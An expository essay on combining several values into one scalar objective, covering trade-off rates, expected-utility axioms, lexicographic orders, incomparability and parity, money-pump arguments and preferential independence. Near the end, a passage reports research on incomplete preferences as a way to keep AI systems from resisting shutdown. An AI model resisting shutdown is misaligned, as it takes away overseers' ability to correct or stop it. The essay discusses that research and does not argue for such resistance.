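# Combining several sources of value into one scalar objective: when it is possible, what the weights mean, and when they stay stable

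## Several values, one scale: the basic ideas

A multi-attribute choice is a choice between options that differ in more than one way that matters to the chooser. For example, one job might pay $12,000 a month and offer 20 free days a year, while another pays $15,000 and offers 10. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices relate to one another, usually represents the chooser's preferences with a function that gives each option a single number, higher for the options she likes better. The most common form is a weighted sum. It scores an option on each dimension (here pay and free days; other authors say attribute, criterion or objective), multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products.

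Suppose that a person finds the two jobs equally good. Suppose also that her value is linear in both dimensions: an extra dollar or an extra day adds the same amount however much she already has. With *p* for monthly pay and *d* for free days, her value for a job is

V = w_p · p + w_d · d

Since the two jobs have equal value, 12,000 w_p + 20 w_d = 15,000 w_p + 10 w_d, so 10 w_d = 3,000 w_p and w_d / w_p = 300. She would give up one free day for $300 more a month, and would pay the same to get one.

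The equation determines only the ratio of the weights. If the weight on pay is 1 and pay is measured in dollars, the weight on days is 300. If pay is measured in thousands of dollars, the weight on days is 0.3. A third analyst might score each dimension from 0 for the worse of the two jobs to 1 for the better, and would get equal weights.

| Scale for pay and days | Weight on pay | Weight on days | Value of first job | Value of second job |
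|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars a month; days | 1 | 300 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Thousands of dollars a month; days | 1 | 0.3 | 18 | 18 |
| Each from 0 (worse job) to 1 (better job) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the rows describe the same person with the same attitude to work and leisure, but someone who saw only the weights might conclude from the first row that she cares most about free time and from the second that she cares most about her career. The weights can also be removed altogether. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Separability*, a flat-hunter adds up "subvalues" for size, location and price, and Schwarz remarks that any weights can be folded into the subvalues. In the job case, one can enter 20 free days as 6 points instead of 0.3 × 20, which leaves no weight to interpret. A glossary in *The benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) defines a weight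 as a scaling constant that indicates the importance of an attribute. A weight is always a scaling constant, but it indicates importance only to someone who knows the scale.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theorists generally start from preferences and derive numbers from them. A preference relation records, for any two options, whether the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If she finds B at least as good as A but not the reverse, she strictly prefers B; if she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that B's number is at least as high as A's exactly when she finds B at least as good as A. Many authors use "value function" when outcomes are certain and keep "utility function" for choices under risk.

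Some comparisons require no weighing. A job with $15,000 a month and 20 free days is a Pareto improvement on both of the original jobs because it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Anyone who wants more money and more leisure will take it. Neither of the original jobs is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the choice between them depends on how the person trades money against leisure.

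Her trade-off rate is how much of one dimension she would give up for one more unit of another, at a given point. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes much the same quantity from the side of compensation, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a lesser achievement on a different one. For a smooth value function the rate between days and pay is

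(∂V/∂d) / (∂V/∂p)

which in the linear case is w_d / w_p, or $300 a day, at every point. The rate has a property that the weights lack. Replace V by any increasing function of V, say its square or its exponential (V is positive here), and the ranking of jobs stays as it was. Both derivatives grow by the same factor, the factor cancels, and the rate is still $300. A trade-off rate therefore follows from the preferences alone, once the units are stated, while a weight also reflects somebody's choice of scale.

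The information a number gives depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal utility function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the agent can compare every pair and her comparisons never form a cycle. Averages of ordinal utilities are not meaningful, because different numbers can represent the same order and give different results. Suppose two options have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and two others have 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but gives the second pair the higher mean, 5 against 3.

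On an interval scale, the relative sizes of differences are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u is an interval-scale utility function for an agent, then so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function is.

A weighted sum needs more than a ranking on each dimension. Suppose an analyst knows only that $15,000 is better than $12,000 and scores the two salaries 2 and 1. With a weight of 0.3 on days, the first job, which pays $12,000, gets 1 + 6 = 7, and the second, which pays $15,000, gets 2 + 3 = 5. Scoring the salaries 10 and 1 keeps the same order but raises the second job's total to 13, so it now beats the first. The weight of 0.3 has no definite meaning here because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of salary scores.

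### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

One way to get an interval scale is to use preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

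This presupposes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that presupposition with four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
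- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does after the same chance of the same third prospect has been mixed into both.

By their theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

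The weights in the theorem's sum are probabilities, not the importance of each value. The theorem treats "$12,000 and 20 days" as one outcome with one utility. Whether that utility splits into a part for pay and a part for days depends on further conditions. A utility function derived from lotteries also reflects attitude to risk as well as strength of preference. A person who values every extra $1,000 equally may still choose a sure $15,000 over an even chance of $12,000 or $18,000 because she dislikes risk. Her utility function is then curved, even though her value function is a straight line.

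Philosophers have challenged transitivity with cases in which different dimensions stand out in different comparisons. Suppose a buyer focuses on speed when she compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. Larry Temkin has argued that her three judgements then need not be transitive. John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot become better or worse merely because of the alternatives it is compared with. If the comparison changes how she sees the car, that change belongs in the option's description. A more practical defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ends up with A again and less money.

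The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example in which many people's choices violate independence. In one choice, people can have $2,400 for certain or a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, they can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many take the certain sum in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. With the utility of nothing at 0, the first choice implies 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) and the second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both. Whether this counts against the people or the axiom is still disputed, but it shows that representing choices by an expected utility is a substantive assumption that real people can violate.

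### Describing an agent by one number, and computing one

The theorem shows that an agent who satisfies every axiom chooses as a maximiser of u would, but she need not represent u in her head. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage read expected utility this way in 1948, claiming that people behave as if they had done the calculation. Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, extends this reading to the rival models that psychologists and behavioural economists have proposed, arguing that the mechanisms in those models also demand more than people can carry out, consciously or not. The opposing view treats the quantities in the theory as real psychological states that help to cause preferences. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls the first view constructivism and the second realism. Elliott's example is probability, but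 the same question arises for value.

Whether brains use a common scale of value is partly an empirical question. *Under construction* (2020), a review of research on the frontal lobes, distinguishes the claim that a common scale is useful for describing behaviour from the claim that it also exists as a neural code. The second claim has serious support. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) uses behavioural, reaction-time and computational work to defend the view that people attach a scalar value to each option and choose the highest. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflects the subjective value of money, smells, tastes and faces alike. One experiment found that activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged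 money for the sight of attractive faces.

Recent work on monkeys, by contrast, suggests that the brain can compare attributes without first combining them into one value. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave macaques choices between options with several attributes, showed each attribute as a separate cue, and tracked the animals' gaze. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of the attribute the animal was attending to, independently of the same option's other attributes. Hayden (2025) argues in *Compare first, evaluate later* that this challenges a central assumption of neuroeconomics, that the brain combines an option's attributes into one value before comparing options. The result comes from one brain region, and separate cues may well encourage comparison attribute by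 attribute, so it does not rule out integration elsewhere or in other tasks.

Choices alone often can't show whether a person totals the value of each option or compares the options one dimension at a time. The person with the two jobs could calculate the totals, 18 and 18, and compare them. She could also see that the first job is $3,000 worse on pay and 10 days better on leisure, and calculate −3 + 0.3 × 10 = 0. The two procedures always give the same result, because a difference of sums is a sum of differences.

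Other procedures that don't use an overall number lead to choices that no such number could explain. Suppose someone compares jobs by pay first, but ignores any gap below $1,000 and decides by free days instead. Her options are X ($12,000, 12 days), Y ($12,600, 11 days) and Z ($13,200, 10 days). She chooses X over Y and Y over Z, since both pay gaps are $600, but Z over X, since that gap is $1,200. These choices form a cycle, so no assignment of a single number to each job can match them. By contrast, the learning algorithms for Atari video games that *Under construction* mentions have to maximise points, so the scalar is part of their task.

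### Three ways in which a weight can appear to move

If the weight on free days was 0.3 last year and is different now, we cannot tell from the weight alone whether the person has changed.

A change of scale affects only the units or range of a dimension. If the analyst switches from thousands of dollars to dollars, the weight goes from 0.3 to 300, but the person would still make the same choices. When scales run from the worst option to the best, adding a job with unusually high pay can also change the weight without changing the person's preferences.

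In a change of position, the trade-off rate changes because the person now has more of one thing and less of another. This can't happen with a linear value function, whose trade-off rate is constant, but it can with diminishing returns. *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance on multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), lists diminishing returns as a reason why value may not follow performance in a straight line. Suppose the value of a job is p + 4.33 · ln d, with pay in thousands. This person is also indifferent between the two original jobs, since 4.33 · ln(20/10) is 3. But with 10 free days she would give up about $433 a month for one more, and with 20 only about $216. The $300 figure is her average rate between the two points. If she moves from the second job to the first, her rate halves while her value function stays the same. A shift in relative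 prices can also change her rate this way, by leading her to a different mix of pay and free days.

A person's preferences change when she ranks the same options differently. After the birth of a child, the person who was indifferent between the two jobs strictly prefers the one with 20 free days, and the other job would have to pay $17,000 to make her indifferent again. Her average rate between 10 and 20 days has risen from $300 to $500 a day.

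Comparing trade-off rates in the same units and at the same point shows why a weight changed. If the rates differ, the preferences have changed; otherwise, the weight changed because of scale or position. The test relies on a judgement about which options count as the same. On Broome's view of description, "20 free days with a small child at home" is arguably a different outcome from "20 free days". If so, the new parent may have had one stable ranking all along.

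The same difficulty arises with time. In an example from *Separability*, a person prefers £100 now to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten. If she keeps the same rule for weighing delay, then ten days later she will prefer the £100. Her ranking of two payments on fixed dates will have reversed, which is a change of preference under the definition used here, even though her rule has stayed the same.

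## When one number can represent several values, and when it cannot

Completeness and the absence of cycles guarantee a utility function for a finite list of jobs, but not when pay and free time vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that adding a third condition, continuity, guarantees one in that case too. Continuity means that if a sequence of jobs approaches job x, and every job in the sequence is at least as good as job y, then x is also at least as good as y. The same must hold for "at most as good".

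Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of such jobs always has a continuous utility function. To get a number for any job in the earlier example, we can find the salary s at which a job with 10 free days would be exactly as good. Such a salary exists if a 10-day job is worse than the given job at $10,000 and better at $20,000. Because the ranking is complete, every salary in that range makes the 10-day job at least as good as the given job, at most as good, or both. Continuity ensures that the set of salaries of each kind includes its own boundary. Two nonempty sets like this can cover an unbroken interval only if they share a point, and at that salary the person is indifferent. For the job with $12,000 and 20 days, s is $15,000. If she always prefers more pay to less, transitivity ensures that a better job has a higher s, so s can serve as the utility.

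The scale is only ordinal, because every strictly increasing function of s is a utility function for her ranking, and no other function is. The theorem also does not guarantee a weighted sum. For example, someone who ranks jobs by the smaller of two scores, one for pay and one for leisure, meets all of Debreu's conditions, but no sum of a pay term and a leisure term matches that ranking.

### Lexicographic orders

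A lexicographic order ranks options by the first dimension and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their letters. Someone who ranked jobs this way, with pay first, would choose one more cent a month over any amount of leisure. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes a similar idea in ethics, called trumping. On the most extreme duty-based theories, the duty not to lie outweighs any amount of utility. Some reinforcement-learning methods also put an AI system's objectives in lexicographic order.

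Such a ranking is complete and transitive but not continuous. Jobs with 10 free days that pay $12,001, $12,000.10, $12,000.01 and so on all beat a job with $12,000 and 20 days, but the job they approach, with $12,000 and 10 days, loses to that job. Debreu's theorem therefore doesn't apply, so it doesn't guarantee a utility function, and in fact none exists, not even a discontinuous one. To prove this, suppose that u is a utility function for the ranking, and let pay take every real value from $12,000 to $15,000.

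- For each salary p, the job (p, 20) beats (p, 10). So u(p, 20) is greater than u(p, 10), and an open interval lies between the two numbers.
- If q is a higher salary than p, then (q, 10) beats (p, 20), so u(q, 10) is greater than u(p, 20). The interval for q lies entirely above the interval for p, and no two intervals overlap.
- Every open interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one for each salary. Because the intervals never overlap, different salaries receive different rationals.

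It follows that there are at least as many rational numbers as there are real numbers between 12,000 and 15,000. But the rationals are countable, which means a single list can contain all of them. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number in an interval, so u cannot exist.

The proof uses only two levels of free time, so it also works if every job offers either 10 or 20 days. The lexicographic ranking has no utility function because pay varies continuously. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, cites the general criterion that a ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense set of options. Roughly, whenever one option is better than another, some member of the set must lie between them or coincide with one of them. Only jobs that pay p can lie between (p, 10) and (p, 20), so the set would need a separate member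 for every salary, and a countable set has too few members.

The obstacle disappears when the values are whole numbers. Suppose x and y range over the whole numbers from 0 to 30, and x takes priority. Then 31x + y represents the lexicographic order. One more unit of x adds 31, and y can add at most 30, so the option with more x always scores higher. If two options have equal x, the one with more y scores higher. For example, (5, 0) scores 155 and (4, 30) scores 154. A weight of 30 on x would be too small, because both options would then score 150.

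The weight of 31 depends on the ceiling for y. If y could reach 40, the option (4, 40) would score 164 and wrongly beat (5, 0). The weight would then have to exceed 40, even though the person's attitude to x and y had not changed. If y had no ceiling, no weight would be large enough. The formula x + y/(y + 1) would still work, because the fraction is always below 1, but it is not a weighted sum of x and y. A single number can therefore represent an absolute priority of one value over another, provided that the options are not too finely graded.

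### The small improvement argument

Completeness is more controversial than continuity. Philosophers usually discuss its failure under the heading of incommensurability, which has two meanings. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit, much as the Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. She notes that people may still be able to rank such values, and Debreu's theorem requires only a ranking, not a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to a pair of options when neither is better and they are not equally good. No utility function can represent such a pair, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

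The leading argument that such pairs exist is the small improvement argument. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call the legal career A and the musical career B, and let A+ be the legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
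3. A+ is not better than B.

Therefore, A and B are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise.

The second premise is hard to deny, because A+ is a Pareto improvement on A. The first and third rest on reflection about the case. Many people who cannot rank the two careers still cannot rank them when one comes with a small raise, so they are not indifferent. An indifferent person, such as the one who found $12,000 with 20 free days exactly as good as $15,000 with 10, would take the second job for one extra dollar. Economists knew a version of the argument that concerns preferences well before Raz's 1986 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited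 to Howard Raiffa.

The step from the premises to the conclusion assumes transitivity. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, points out that if we assume completeness instead, the same premises count against transitivity. A and B are then equally good by the first premise, and since A+ is better than A but not better than B, transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that the argument can count against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to trust transitivity more. A utility function requires both conditions, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to give up representing these values with a single number, whichever condition they reject.

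### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz thought that the options in such cases are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. He also thought that certain relationships require people to regard them as incomparable. Someone offered money to leave her spouse for a month is usually indignant, and Raz traced this partly to what refusing to measure companionship against money means in a marriage. Chang replies that the attitude is lopsided, because people who would not sell a friendship might gladly pay for one, whereas incomparability holds in both directions.

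Incomparability also seems to make rational choice impossible, because if the careers are incomparable in everything that matters to the choice, it is hard to see what could justify taking one over the other. Amartya Sen's account of maximisation avoids this problem by requiring only that the chosen option is not worse than any alternative, which is true of both careers. But this requirement allows a series of individually justified choices that together leave a person worse off, which is the basis of the money-pump argument below.

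Chang holds that the careers are comparable after all, through a fourth relation that she calls parity. Her examples in *The Possibility of Parity* include the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and accounting and skydiving as careers. To show that such items are comparable, she imagines making one of them gradually worse. We can apply her argument to Raz's case by starting with a legal career so dull and badly paid that it is clearly worse than the musical one, then improving it in small steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes A. Chang claims that no such step can make two comparable items incomparable. If so, A and B are comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

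Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", as in the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet repeated removals do. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects to how Chang describes the difference between two items on a par. Chang says the difference is real but favours neither item, like the distance between London and Glasgow. Carlson replies that distance belongs to a pair of places, whereas goodness belongs to each item separately. If the items differ in quality rather than amount, parity starts to look like incomparability.

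Carlson nevertheless shows how to define parity using only "better than". In one of the cases his definition covers, neither career A nor career B is better than the other, and a third career C is better than A but not better than B, although everything better than C is also better than B. The idea is that A and B are close enough in value that a large enough improvement to one would make it better than the other.

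John Broome argues that there is no gap to explain, because "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and some comparisons are borderline cases. In those cases, the first and third premises of the small improvement argument are neither true nor false. Espinoza likewise argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from this indeterminacy.

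Broome's positive case depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. Suppose legal careers are lined up from excellent to dreadful, and those in a middle stretch are incomparable with the musical career. If the upper edge of that stretch were vague, it would be indeterminate whether some legal careers near the edge were better than the musical one, but false that they were worse. By the principle, they would simply be better, so the edge would have to be sharp. Broome thinks that vagueness is undeniable and concludes that there is no incomparable stretch. Several philosophers, including Carlson and Elson, have published counterexamples to the principle.

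Even without it, vagueness is the simpler explanation, because everybody already accepts that value words have borderline cases. Chang answers that hard choices differ from borderline cases. Once people stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, there is nothing more to find out about whether he is bald, but stipulating that the legal career counts as better leaves open how the careers actually compare.

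Alternatively, one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and nobody can tell which. Donald Regan has defended this view. Flanigan and Halstead, in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (2018), reach it through epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know. If that theory is true, they argue, the options in small improvement cases are comparable, and people mistake their ignorance of the ranking for the absence of one. Derek Parfit, who proposed a relation of "imprecise" equality close to parity, rejected this explanation, holding that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". The small raise also makes the ignorance view harder to accept. Someone who thought the careers exactly equal would expect the raise to make one better, so she must instead suppose that a larger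 difference remains hidden even after she has examined both careers thoroughly.

If the ignorance view is right, a single scale of value exists even though people cannot tell where their options fall on it. On Broome's view, there are many scales, one for each admissible way of making "better" precise. Incomparability and parity both rule out a single scale. Parity lets the person say that the two careers are on a par, but she still cannot represent that relation by assigning each career a number.

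### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent an agent's incomplete preferences. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem without completeness. If an agent's preferences over lotteries meet the remaining conditions, with continuity in a suitable form, there is a set of utility functions such that she finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q exactly when P has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, she does not rank the two lotteries.

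Suppose a person is sure that a free day is worth between $200 and $400 a month to her, but has no settled rate within that range. If p is her monthly pay in thousands of dollars and d is her number of free days, the two functions p + 0.2d and p + 0.4d are enough to describe her preferences.

| Job | Value at $200 a day | Value at $400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 and 20 days | 16 | 20 |
| $15,000 and 10 days | 17 | 19 |
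| $15,100 and 10 days | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| $16,500 and 10 days | 18.5 | 20.5 |

She has a range of trade-off rates rather than a single one. She has no preference between $12,000 with 20 days and $15,000 with 10, and raising the $15,000 salary by $100 does not give her one. If the raise is $1,500, both functions favour the 10-day job and so does she. She has no preference while the 10-day job pays between $14,000 and $16,000. Below that range she prefers the 20-day job, and above it she prefers the 10-day job. Adding a third function with a rate of $300 would not change her preferences, because it is the average of the other two and so agrees with them whenever they agree with each other.

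This fits a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rabinowicz counts one item as better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two items as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each permissible ranking can then supply one function in the set.

A simpler model gives each option a single interval of values and counts one option as better than another when its whole interval lies higher. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no such model can accommodate parity. One difficulty arises when each career has a version with a raise, A+ and B+, but neither raise makes that career better than the other. B+ is better than B, so the bottom of B+ lies above the top of B. A+ is not better than B, so the bottom of A+ is no higher than the top of B. B+ is not better than A, so the bottom of B+ is no higher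 than the top of A. It follows that the bottom of A+ is below the top of A, so the model implies that A+ is not better than A, when in fact it is. Two utility functions avoid this contradiction if one favours law, the other favours music, and both add a little for a raise.

Risk is a harder test for the set of functions. Caspar Hare devised a case in which a coin toss decides between careers. Option X yields A+ on heads and B+ on tails, while option Y yields B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the person has no preference between what X gives her and what Y gives her. Yet every function u in her set favours X, because

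½u(A+) + ½u(B+) > ½u(A) + ½u(B)

Hare agrees that she should choose X, since she is then certain to get an improved career. His critics find it hard to say what makes X better when its outcome is not better whether the coin lands heads or tails. Anyone who adopts the representation of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok must agree with Hare.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) proposes a similar representation for choices without lotteries. His example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone, but will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. A two-member committee behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any change. Wentworth argues that committees with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The smallest number of members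 needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

One number per option can represent all of this agent's strict preferences, for instance with cheese at 0, pepperoni at 1, mushroom at 2 and both at 3. But these numbers also rank mushroom above pepperoni, although the agent prefers neither, and swapping the two would fit its strict preferences equally well. Wentworth treats the missing preference as a tendency to keep whatever the agent already has. He applies this to financial markets, where traders accept only exchanges that make none of them worse off. Two markets with the same prices can behave differently because past trades have distributed wealth differently among the traders, so no single utility function describes how a market responds to prices.

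### Money pumps against incomplete preferences

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose the agent to loss. Suppose that a person has the better legal career, A+, and has no preference between the musical career, B, and either A+ or the ordinary legal career, A. She may then swap A+ for B, and later B for A. Since she prefers A+ to A, she would pay a small fee to go back, which would leave her where she began but with less money. Her preferences allow these swaps but, unlike cyclic preferences, do not require them.

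One reply is that success in law or music requires commitment, so anyone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes either career worth choosing. Chang adds that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing herself to it, which is then a reason not to switch. Such a commitment protects her, but it does so by giving her a preference she did not have before. Broome allows her to change her mind as long as she repudiates the earlier choice, and he finds her condition puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once.

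A more general reply keeps the original preferences and adds a rule that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The person who gave up A+ for B must now refuse A, which is worse than A+. She ends with B, which is not worse than A+, so she has lost nothing by her own preferences. She may still take A in other situations, for example if her first and only choice is between A and B.

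Johan Gustafsson, who has defended the money-pump argument in a book, rejects the rule. At the second choice, only A and B are available, and A is not worse than B. He sees no reason why an option that is no longer available should count against A. This assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. Thornley argues more broadly that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that might be false. Separability is attractive, but it is close to what is in dispute. A person who remembers why she turned down A+ for B seems to have an understandable reason to keep B, and the rule prevents the loss whether or not rationality requires separability.

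Avoiding losses is a weaker condition than taking every available gain, and this distinction is central to *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). An agent that trades only when it prefers the alternative is safe from the pump above. But if the offers come in the reverse order, it misses a gain. It starts with A, refuses to trade A for B, and so never gets the chance to trade B for A+.

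This problem led Wentworth to change his mind. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. In their example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but John vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes.

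Such a deal might be unfair if one kind of offer came up more often, so Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery. Suppose, ignoring knock-on effects, that John's veto would block 20 trades and David's would block 40. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one half. On average, 20 trades then lead into anchovy and 20 lead out of it. The expected amount of anchovy is unchanged, and 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, so both members gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this type are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself does better by completing them. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade.

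Thornley answered in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the agent misses A+ because of the veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. An agent that foresees that B leads to A+ can accept B, since it has no preference against doing so, and then take A+. An agent that cannot foresee this will miss A+, but it won't know that it has, so it has no motive to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

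Wentworth replied that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley's solution is to treat the uncertain prospect as a lottery. If there is an even chance that A+ will become available after B, and the agent would then take it with probability p, accepting B gives the agent a 0.5p chance of ending up with A+ and otherwise leaves it with B. If the agent prefers either this lottery or A, it chooses the one it prefers, and if it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. This seems to answer the charge that the agent must follow a plan worse than another it could have followed.

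It does not show that the agent would resist its preferences becoming complete. Wentworth noted that in Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them, and Thornley conceded that this is a serious limitation. It matters to him because he hopes that AI systems with suitable gaps in their preferences would not resist being shut down, and a system indifferent to losing those gaps cannot be relied on to keep them. Another participant observed that the rule about rejected options may itself fill the gaps over time, since each choice across a gap restricts later ones. Thornley accepted this but thought the process might take very long or never finish.

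Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, the pressure is only towards some complete ranking. The person who values a free day at between $200 and $400 could settle on $250 or $350, and either rate would preserve every strict preference she already has. At $250, she would take the job with $15,000 and 10 days; at $350, she would take the one with $12,000 and 20. Her original preferences don't favour either rate, so the one she adopts will partly reflect a decision, not only what she already valued.

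## When a weighted sum is justified

A weighted sum requires that an option's score on each dimension not depend on its levels on the others. Nobody can observe these scores directly, but the agent can report how she ranks whole options. Conjoint measurement is the theory of what such a sum implies about that ranking. Debreu published a first version in 1960, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey reached a similar result by a different route in 1964.

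Since weights can be folded into the single-dimension value functions, the question is when a ranking of options x = (x₁, …, xₙ) has a utility function of the form

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

### Preferential independence

In a weighted sum, if two jobs offer the same number of free days, the free-days term adds the same amount to both totals and cannot affect which is higher. A sum therefore requires preferential independence. A set of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest if the agent ranks options that differ only within the set the same way, whatever the fixed levels of the rest. If this is true of every set, the dimensions are mutually preferentially independent. Abbas and Sun (2015), in *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, call this one of the most widely used conditions for constructing a utility function.

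A weighted sum cannot represent preferences in which the better wine depends on the dish. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. A sum would add one fixed amount for red wine and another for white, so whichever wine added more would be better with both dishes. A taste for variety causes the same problem over time, as when someone wants steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today.

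With three or more dimensions, the condition also requires that the trade-off rate between any two dimensions not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose a person values a job at p + 0.1·d·h, where p is monthly pay in thousands of dollars, d is the number of free days, and h scores the surroundings from 1 for an industrial estate to 5 for the seaside. She always wants more of each, but she would give up $100 × h a month for a free day, so the rate at which she trades pay for leisure depends on where the job is. At h = 3 the rate is $300, and she is indifferent between $12,000 with 20 free days and $15,000 with 10. At the seaside she prefers the job with 20 free days, which she values at 22 against 20 for the other. On the industrial estate she prefers the better-paid job, which she values at 16 against 14. No sum of a pay term, a leisure term and a surroundings term can reproduce this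 reversal.

A sensible rule for ranking options can violate this condition. *Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) describes planners who judge a schedule by whichever constraint it satisfies least well. Suppose schedules A and B both satisfy the first constraint to degree 0.6, but A satisfies the second to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.7. B is better, because its lowest score is 0.6 and A's is 0.5. If both satisfied the first constraint only to degree 0.3, they would tie at 0.3. The planners' preference about one constraint therefore depends on the level the schedules share on the other.

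With five dimensions, an analyst would in principle have to check 30 sets for preferential independence. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman found a shortcut. Two sets overlap if they share a dimension and neither contains the other. Gorman proved that if two overlapping sets are each preferentially independent, then so are their union, the part they share, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two outer parts combined. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) extends this result to choices under risk.

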